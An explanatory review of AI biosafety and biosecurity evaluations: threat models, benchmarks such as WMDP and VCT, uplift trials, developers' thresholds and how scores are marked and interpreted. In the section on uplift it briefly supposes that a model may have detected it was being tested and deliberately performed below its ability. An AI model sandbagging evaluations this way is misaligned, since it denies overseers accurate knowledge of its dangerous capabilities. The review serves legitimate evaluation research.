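# Evaluating the biological risks of AI: methods, peer review, validation and the guidance regulators have

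## What AI biosafety evaluations test, and for whom

AI biosafety evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence system could help someone cause harm with biology. Companies that build AI models, government institutes and independent research groups run them, often before a new model is released to the public. Some consist of a few hundred exam questions that a computer marks in minutes, while others are trials in which volunteers attempt a task with an AI system's help. All of them respond to the worry that AI systems can now explain specialised science to people without training and can help to design new proteins and genomes. Biologists call these abilities "dual use" because they also serve medicine, so developers want to know fairly precisely what a model can do before they restrict it.

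### Biosafety and biosecurity

The field's name is a little misleading. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. A technician who works in a ventilated cabinet and wears gloves is practising biosafety. The same glossary defines biosecurity as the protection and control of biological material, technology and information to prevent their theft, misuse or deliberate release. Staff vetting and information security are biosecurity measures.

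Biosafety and biosecurity overlap. WHO's definition of biosecurity also covers accidental loss and accidental unauthorised access, and WHO treats the two fields as a continuum with shared tools such as inventory control and staff training. (Farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" to mean keeping out invasive species.) For AI, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a simpler distinction, in which biosecurity concerns the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and biosafety concerns accidents that arise from legitimate research.

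By that distinction, most published AI evaluations are biosecurity tests, whatever their titles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has a classification of "AI-bio safety evaluations" that organizes hazardous knowledge by the steps someone would take to create and release a biological weapon. They are called "safety" evaluations because AI companies use the word to mean preventing any serious harm from a model. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers that treat biological misuse as a critical risk in their safety evaluations.

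Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that evaluators should give priority to capabilities that could lead to large outbreaks, through accident or misuse. But evaluators can learn little about one of these risks from a test for the other. Tests for misuse measure how much a model helps someone who intends harm. A test for accidents might check whether a model gives a well-meaning student poor advice about containment, and a model could do badly on that while offering nothing of value to an attacker. It is therefore worth keeping the plain meanings of biosafety, which concerns accidents, and biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse.

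### Two kinds of system

General-purpose models are the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are trained on enormous quantities of text and handle many subjects, including biology. Pannu and colleagues define biological AI models as those trained on substantial quantities of biological data or capable of meaningfully manipulating such data. AlphaFold3, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, proposing sequences likely to fold into a structure that a researcher supplies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 such tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

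General-purpose models and biological models need different tests. A general-purpose model produces text, which an expert can read and mark, but a biological model often produces a sequence, and nobody can tell what the molecule would do by reading it. Evaluators need either a laboratory or additional software that predicts the molecule's structure and effects. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* argues that current practice has a gap, because safety benchmarks for LLMs work mainly in natural language and include no such predictors.

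The skill required also used to keep the two apart, because running a biological model took programming and some structural biology. Users now need less of that skill. A general-purpose model can serve as an agent, meaning that it plans steps, runs code and calls other programs, including biological AI models. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research institute RAND, examined whether seven such agents chose suitable tools for a given task, then followed them through case studies with two tools. The agents managed the initial interactions, which could reduce the expertise a user needs.

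Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, gave 15 general-purpose models a series of protein-design tasks. They concluded that such models can substantially lower barriers to protein design but remain inconsistent in planning and in combining biological knowledge with tool use. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may not be as inconsistent. Cai and colleagues also note that earlier biosecurity assessments mostly examined LLMs or biological models in isolation. A design tool that only specialists can run and a chatbot that cannot design anything may each look unremarkable when tested alone, but together they could let a non-specialist design proteins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the prospect of agents that coordinate several tools across a whole research workflow.

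### Four things a test can examine

"We tested the model" can mean at least four things. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes them most clearly. It is the overview of a group of evaluators that the non-profit convenes with Concordia AI.

Evaluators may test a model on its own, without web search or other tools. For example, they may give it a hundred exam questions on cell biology and mark the answers against a key. The score estimates what the model knows or can work out alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run many such tests after training a model but before adding protections, because refusals would hide the knowledge they are trying to measure.

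A configured system is the model together with its standing instructions, settings, tools, any active safeguards and the software that lets it work in steps. In one harmless task, an agent could write code for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves measured drops between tubes, and evaluators would check whether the code runs. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of biological tasks for such agents. Results depend on details that are easy to overlook. According to NTI, setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators do not always report the setting.

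Safeguard tests check whether refusals, filters and access controls stop a model from giving harmful help. Suppose a developer sets a filter to block all requests for a certain soft-drink recipe, then pays testers to try to get the recipe anyway and counts their successes. A low count is evidence that the filter works in that configuration, but not that the underlying model doesn't know the recipe. In the ABLE tests, seven of the 15 models refused every task. Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering, so the tests don't measure whether those seven models can design proteins.

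Finally, evaluators can run an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI's help with people who don't. For example, they might give half of a class of students an AI assistant and the other half only a search engine, ask everyone to plan an experiment on how temperature affects yeast, and compare the plans. How to interpret the results depends on who took part, what they had to do, what other help they had, and whether there were enough participants to detect a difference large enough to matter in practice.

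### Why no score is a measure of risk

NTI also states that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. WHO defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an incident and the severity of its consequences, and an exam score, a refusal rate or a difference between two groups of students measures neither.

To infer risk from a test score, an analyst needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. The analyst also needs evidence that the capability would remove a bottleneck on that path or make the harm worse. If an attacker's main difficulty is access to materials or manual skill, a model that scores ten points higher on a biology exam changes the risk little. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an interview that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway,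 and that researchers rely on "snapshots" because end-to-end risk is so hard to test.

How much an AI model helps also depends on the money, skill and equipment an actor already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI may add a missing rung. The same model can therefore help a novice little and a well-equipped laboratory a good deal. The paper also contrasts two studies of people using AI. In one, non-experts with an AI model had much better odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol than those with the internet alone. In the other, a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task. Writing a plan is a different achievement from carrying it out, and even the laboratory task was a safe substitute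 for the harmful act. Studies of this type do not show how likely a person is to attempt that act.

### Ruling a capability out, or in

Evaluators can try to establish whether a model has a dangerous capability without measuring the risk it poses. Rule-out evidence supports the claim that the capability is absent, and rule-in evidence supports the claim that it is present. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes "rule out" and "rule in" thresholds as scores that, once met, imply high confidence that the capability is absent or present, respectively.

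In one worked example, an evaluator uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator declares in advance that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. The questions are much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to give that help. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, so the evaluator would need to run further tests.

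A low score can change an evaluator's estimate much more than a high score. For example, suppose the evaluator initially puts the probability that a model has the dangerous capability at 50%. Suppose also that a model with the capability would score below the threshold 2% of the time, and a model without it 50% of the time. A low score lowers the probability to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4%. A high score raises it only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66%.

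The calculation also shows that a low score is weak evidence against a capability if the testers made little effort to draw out the model's best performance. Suppose that, as a result, a capable model would fall below the line 40% of the time. The probability that a low-scoring model is capable is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the score. According to NTI, low performance helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers elicited the system adequately.

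Researchers doubt that many tests meet this condition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. Ruling one out becomes harder as AI advances, because stronger models pass the easy tests, which then can't rule out anything. Developers must then decide without either kind of evidence.

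### Where the results appear

Published evaluations come in several forms, and the forms differ in who checked the work before it appeared.

| Kind of publication | Who checks it first | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Independent experts whom an editor selects | Review can take months, during which newer models appear |
| Conference paper | Independent experts, to a fixed deadline | In machine learning, leading conferences carry as much weight as journals |
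| Workshop paper | Reviewers for a smaller meeting, often attached to a conference | Review is usually lighter and the work may be unfinished |
| Preprint | No independent reviewers; the host site does basic screening | The authors may later submit it to a journal or conference |
| Institute's report | The institute, under its own rules | Quality control varies between institutes |
| System card | The developer of the model | The developer is reporting on its own product |

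Pannu and colleagues published their article in a peer-reviewed journal, the ABLE study is a preprint, and Lee and colleagues' work is an institute report. Lists of evaluations tend to mix these types of publication. The Frontier Model Forum's table of public evaluations, for example, has 18 entries. Six are developers' model or system cards, and the eight labeled "Paper" include a RAND report.

System cards, also called model cards or model reports, need the most care because developers base their claims on the results in them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model, and says they let third parties examine the methods. McCaslin and colleagues are more critical, writing that many cards look like scientific preprints but omit basic details of method. Some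 cards also use altered versions of published benchmarks. For its o3 system card, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice set on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. This probably made the test better, but scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the published one.

### Who uses the results

Developers are the first users of these evaluations, which help them decide whether to release a model, who may have access to it and which safeguards it needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual process. A company sets a capability threshold beyond which severe harm becomes possible, then tests the model on proxy tasks to estimate how close it is to that threshold. Because the company can't run the tests constantly, it leaves a safety margin, which it may measure in months or in training compute, and acts when results show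 the model is within that margin.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic did not claim that the model had reached that level. It applied the protections as a precaution because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

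Regulators use the same results more narrowly, to check whether a company has met its duties. The European Union's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for providers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists those providers among its intended readers, along with policymakers who must judge how rigorous an evaluation was.

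Outside assessors both produce results and check them. SecureBio, a US non-profit whose researchers wrote the ABLE study, builds biological tests. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with the evaluation group METR, develops methods for assessing models before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies increasingly rely on such assessors but often limit their time, information and access to the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

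## Turning a feared harm into a question a test can answer

An evaluator needs to write a threat model before any test can answer the question "could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" The threat model should describe the actor, the setting and the broad steps to harm, and identify the step at which most attempts would fail. The evaluator can then ask whether AI makes that step easier, or makes the outcome worse if the attempt succeeds.

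The setting includes equipment, money, time and how the model is released. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, may be able to remove its safeguards, which is harder for a chatbot's customer. A testable question might be whether a science graduate working alone for three months with a public chatbot completes a certain laboratory step more often than a similar graduate with only a search engine. Evaluators can study this with a harmless task that needs the same skill.

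*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), a perspective on deliberate biological threats, compares two versions of the same scenario, one with AI and one without. Each version has a probability and a consequence, and AI increases the risk if it raises either of them without lowering the other by as much. The paper divides the path to harm into six broad steps and gives each an illustrative rating. In these ratings, success is likely at the early steps, which mostly involve ideas and information, and unlikely where someone has to make and test a physical agent. AI's effect on the later steps may therefore matter more.

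The limiting step also varies between actors. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, a lack of materials or information might stop an individual with few resources, while a state might bypass controls on them entirely. A test designed around the individual's limiting step would therefore reveal little about the state.

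### Why the hardest step matters most

The chance of completing a path depends heavily on its limiting step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain kind of person has a 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5 chance of completing steps A to E, respectively. Their chance of completing all five is the product, about 0.0011, or one success in roughly 900 attempts.

If step A is background reading, an AI system that explained everything perfectly would raise the success rate at that step from 0.9 to 1.0 and multiply the overall chance of success by only 1.11. If step D needs practical skill, and a model coaches people well enough to raise their success rate from 0.05 to 0.2, the overall chance becomes four times as high, even though four people in five still fail at D. A perfect score on a test of step A would therefore be less worrying than a 20% success rate on step D.

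Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the exact chance of completing them all only if each rate is the chance of completing a step for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. Evaluators often have estimates from separate tests instead. Multiplying those assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. But people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others. Suppose one person in ten has training, trained people always complete both of two steps, and nobody else completes either. Each step has a success rate of 0.1, so multiplication gives 0.01, but the true rate for completing both is 0.1.

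*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common thresholds across AI companies, addresses this by estimating each step for one level of skill at a time. It also points out that some steps have alternative routes. A simple product understates the risk in those cases. If there were two independent ways to complete step D, each with a 0.05 chance, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, and the overall probability would almost double.

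AI may also help with several steps at once. A model that doubled the chance at each of B, C, D and E would multiply the overall chance by 16, but a test of any one step would show only a doubling. Probability and consequence are also linked. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* notes that a more dangerous organism may be harder to obtain, and that a more severe outbreak may prompt a stronger public-health response, which would limit the harm.

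### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Quantitative risk modelling replaces invented numbers like these with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure developed at SaferAI. The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. They then break each scenario into four quantities: the number of actors who would try, the number of attempts each would make in a year, the chance of completing the steps of the attack, and the damage a successful attack would cause. They estimate all four for a world without LLMs as a baseline, so that they can calculate how much risk AI adds.

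Nobody can directly observe how often a new model would help an attacker, so Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as "key risk indicators", meaning indirect evidence for quantities in the risk model. They use a benchmark only if the best AI models still score well below the maximum, researchers in the field consider it meaningful, and its tasks resemble the step being assessed. Trials with people would be more comprehensive, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

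No formula converts a benchmark score into a probability, so experts have to estimate it. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely the actor would be to complete the step with help from a model that could solve that task but none harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

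The researchers fit a probability distribution to each answer. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from these distributions and calculates the total risk each time. This produces a range of possible totals, which can be very wide. In the five-step example, if experts could say only that the chance at step D was between 0.01 and 0.2, the total could be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.0045, even if the other four steps were known exactly.

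The simulation accounts for the experts' stated uncertainty but not for every source of error. If a benchmark measures the wrong skill, or the scenario omits a route that attackers would use, running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events account for much of the harm. The method also doesn't account for the possibility that more people would try an attack as success became more likely.

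Another problem is that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also asked LLMs to play the part of experts. The LLMs' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, which is encouraging but doesn't settle whether LLMs can replace people.

Murray and colleagues tested the procedure on cyberattacks, for which there are records of real incidents. Biology has very few such records. Anterola and colleagues call the biological figures "structured expert priors", meaning organised judgements made before any data, because nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, though, because 20 years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a constant rate as high as about one every seven years.

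### How far AI helps along the path

Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to biology in July 2026, and their findings differ greatly between parts of the path. They conclude that uplift is large and near its ceiling for information tasks, such as planning and reviewing literature, because a set of long-form questions is now saturated. This evidence is indirect because the questions test the model, not people using it.

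They find that uplift in design and practical know-how is substantial and still increasing. In tests that also measured the model alone, the best models scored about 52% on virology troubleshooting, against roughly 22% for experts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a task that involved predicting and designing biological sequences.

Anterola and colleagues describe uplift for the full chain of steps as low, uncertain and uneven. In Anthropic's trials, the ratio of protocol scores with AI to those without rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

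This is roughly the pattern we would expect if AI had helped much more with step A than with step D. The pattern may not last. Anterola and colleagues warn that design tools and laboratory automation could turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI handles better. They cite systems that already plan experiments or assist people with lab work, although none demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. They treat the physical bottleneck as an assumption that evaluators should keep checking.

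They had hoped to propose a minimum threshold at which every company would have to add protections. They could do so for cyberattacks, because evaluators can watch a model succeed or fail at an entire attack on a simulated network. They could not propose one for biology, because no single biological evaluation covers the full chain of steps, is accepted by the field and still leaves room for models to score higher.

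### How developers write their thresholds

In the meantime, developers rely on thresholds written in words to decide what to do with their models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

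OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help they could not have had without it. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What it makes possible | Stated baseline |
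|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
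| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the system works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel one | None |

CB-1 and High are similar, but CB-2 and Critical have different consequences. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic says it will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

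None of the four thresholds contains a number, and they depend heavily on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic states that it cannot yet say in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The earlier wording of CB-2, for example, covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already did this if the wording was read literally.

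Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The capability requirement is now stricter, because a model must replace scarce expertise and not merely help. But the threshold also covers less extreme outcomes than the old version, which referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A claim that a model is below CB-2 therefore means something different before and after the revision.

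OpenAI's wording may change too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after a model came close to the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place that model at the Critical level.

### Uplift compared with what?

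The baselines in the table matter because uplift is often expressed as a multiplier. "5x uplift" could describe an increase from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 5, or from 10,000 to 50,000. The first adds 4 successes and the second adds 40,000. The baseline also limits how large the multiplier can be, since a 50% success rate can at most double.

The choice of comparison can change the multiplier even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose 10% of participants complete a task with the tools of 2021, 25% with the best AI model of 2023, 45% with the best model already on the market and 50% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 5x over the 2021 tools, 2x over the 2023 model and about 1.1x over the best model already on the market.

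The current rival is the right baseline for measuring what one more release would add. But if every developer used it, each could truthfully report a small increase while the total risk rose a lot. Using a fixed date as the baseline prevents this, although it also attributes the effects of everything released since then to the new model.

A multiplier needs a stated quantity and baseline, since it may refer to marks for a written plan or to completed tasks. Both sides of a comparison also need to involve similar effort. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* describes a machine-learning method that improved a biological engineering result nearly 29-fold over a traditional method. The team had spent more than a year developing it, and traditional engineers could have run many more rounds of their own in that time.

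### Should evaluators test novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whose performance matters most. One argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt an attack, in a country with 50 million adults of whom 100,000 are trained biologists. There would then be about 50 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. If each untrained attacker had the 0.0011 chance of success from the five-step example, a trained one would need to succeed more than half the time for the two groups to have the same expected number of successful attacks.

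Novices may also have more to gain, since an expert can already complete many of the steps. They are easier to study, too, because researchers can recruit a large group with similarly little experience, whereas two experts may differ so much in skill that a fair comparison is difficult.

But the calculation assumes that the intent to cause harm is equally common in both groups and that all attacks are equally harmful. The few historical cases give some reason to doubt the first assumption. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which attempted anthrax attacks in Japan in 1993, had members with graduate training, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. The second assumption is also doubtful, because an expert might be able to create something worse than any known agent. CB-2 and Critical are meant to cover that possibility.

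The strongest reason to test experts may be that a model could become useful to them well before it is useful to anyone else, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If so, trials with novices give a late warning and could show no effect even when trained people are making real gains. This is still a hypothesis, since experts may already know most of what a model could tell them. Anterola and colleagues note that many current evaluations concentrate on novices, which makes progress towards the upper thresholds hard to see.

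Many people also fall between the two labels. The "novice" in OpenAI's framework has a basic technical background, so a trial with complete beginners might understate what that person could do. Graduate students and technicians have even more training and may lack only one particular skill.

Which group to test probably depends on the decision the test will inform. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both treating their strongest models as if they had reached the lower thresholds. Another trial with novices would therefore change little about how they protect those models, while a clear result with trained teams could change a lot. A developer that plans to release a model's weights openly can't rely on safeguards users can remove, so it also needs to know what a novice could do with the model.

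## Testing a model's biological knowledge and skill with benchmarks

Trials with people take months to organise, so evaluators usually begin with benchmarks, which test only the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators can give each new model the same tasks and compare its score with those of older models and human experts. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes how SecureBio designs each benchmark to measure one specific capability. Evaluators can then combine the benchmarks that are relevant to one route to harm, and choose a different combination if another route becomes more worrying.

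### Writing the questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is one of the best-documented public question sets. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) began with threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Academics and consultants in each field then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what an attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The preprint contains 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 each. The conference version contains 3,668, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

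Public test questions about the most dangerous knowledge could spread it, so Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material and asked about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of that knowledge. The benchmark is therefore a proxy, and it works only if models that lack the tested knowledge also tend to lack the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues consider a low score a sign that a model probably can't help much with misuse, but they don't consider a high score proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

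A question is also a poor test of skill if anyone can look up the answer. Writers can check for this by giving a draft question and a search engine to a scientist from another field, and discarding the question if that person gets it right. Götting and colleagues addressed this problem in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025. Many of its 322 questions cover practical knowledge that virologists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists several statements about it, and the model must select all the correct ones. According to Epoch AI, experts scored 22.1%. They had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, so the answers were evidently hard to find.

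That 22.1% is an expert baseline, which helps readers interpret a model's score, but the comparison can mislead. A model usually takes the whole test, while each expert answers only the questions closest to their own work, which favours the experts. But people also get tired and may not try hard on a test that doesn't affect them, which can lower their scores. A median also hides the best performers, who may be the people who matter most in a threat model.

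### Running the test and marking it

Evaluators must choose settings carefully because they can change a model's score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others. Reflection used the recommended settings and the highest reasoning effort for each model, allowed up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per response, and ran every automated benchmark three times. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a search for the standing instructions that would help a programming model perform best. On text-only biology and chemistry questions, the model did best with no standing instructions.

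Formatting can also hide correct answers. Some models in Reflection's tests copied a dollar sign from the answer template. The marking software would have treated these clear answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before marking. Meta used another LLM to extract answers from badly formatted responses.

Refusals are harder to score. On three of its four question sets, Reflection marked refusals as wrong answers, so a model that often refused could appear to know less than it did. On the fourth, World-Class Biology, it counted refusals separately, and excluding them raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. But models refuse different questions, so excluding refusals means each model is scored on a slightly different set of questions.

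The scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. On a four-option question, a random guess is right 25% of the time. VCT gives credit only if a model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With six statements there are 64 possible selections, so a random guess would be right less than 2% of the time.

This rule also magnifies differences in skill. If someone judges each of six statements correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁶. That is 0.21 if *p* is 0.77, which is close to the experts' score on VCT's text-only questions, and 0.53 if *p* is 0.90, which is close to Beam's. A model can therefore score two and a half times as high as a virologist while being only moderately better at judging individual statements. A score of 21% also does not mean that virologists know only a fifth of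 what their work requires.

Open-ended questions prevent guessing, but their answers are harder to mark. Experts can grade them against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain, but this is slow. Many evaluators now use LLMs as graders. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried this at RAND and concluded that their automated grader needed a more rigorous accuracy study. They also struggled to write rubrics that were clear and properly handled the order of steps.

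Reflection used a jury of three LLMs and took the majority verdict. If each juror were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But LLMs often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. All three jurors were also among the 13 models under test, so they may have favoured answers in their own style.

### How precise the scores are

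A benchmark is a sample of the questions that experts could have written, so its scores are subject to chance. For a model that scores 52% on 107 questions, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 107), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 9.5 points on either side of the score.

Asking the same 107 questions three times generally gives less information than asking 321 different questions. If the model gives the same answers each time, the extra runs add no information and the interval stays the same. Even if its success on every question were purely random, the interval would shrink only to about 5.5 percentage points on either side.

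Meta estimates its intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Meta points out that the interval combines uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from variation between a model's responses. Running the model more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between responses.

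Reflection's results from November 2026 are among the latest on biological question sets. They cover 13 open-weight models.

| Question set | Questions used | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text-only questions | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
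| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

Beam and GLM-5.2 differ by fewer than five questions on VCT, a gap that could easily be due to chance, although a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. Beam leads the pathogen test by less than one question. The gaps between the leading models and the experts are much larger. All 13 models exceeded the human reference on both the molecular biology and pathogen tests.

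These scores continue a rapid rise. In 2024, GPT-4 scored about 82% on WMDP's biology questions. Cai reports that GPT-4o, released that year, matched the median virologist on VCT, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. The size of the rise since 2025 is uncertain because the 2026 figures come from a revised VCT with 279 questions, and Reflection used only the questions that needed no images.

Developers of closed models also commission such tests before release. In one assessment, an unreleased model exceeded earlier record scores but still had blind spots on dual-use topics. SecureBio, which ran the assessment, concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained an important concern.

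### From exam questions to research tasks

Multiple-choice questions mainly test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, and troubleshooting questions test whether it can apply practical knowledge to a problem someone else has described. Researchers also have to find information, interpret data and decide what to do next. LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test more of this work. It includes tasks on searching the literature, reading figures, working with DNA and protein sequences, and finding what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. When it appeared, biologists outscored leading models on most parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on the protocol questions, against an expert baseline of 54%.

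LAB-Bench still divides research into short questions with known answers. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biological benchmarks are too narrow and concentrate on knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. Their benchmark has 750 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) lists reconciling conflicting results and designing difficult experiments among the things researchers must do. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a similar test for computational biology, in which agents must decide whether a pattern in the data reflects biology or noise.

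BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, tests agents on 100 everyday laboratory tasks that require interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI explains in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that charts and images from scientific papers are a poor substitute for such data because scientists select them for publication. Laboratory workers see failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in places.

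Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, which is unrelated to the benchmark LAB-Bench, tested whether agents could choose the next experiment. They built 20 tasks, each from a decision in real drug-discovery or genomics records. They gave each agent the evidence available at the time and withheld the laboratory's decision. Each task had 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them (95% interval 34 to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Agents passed 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

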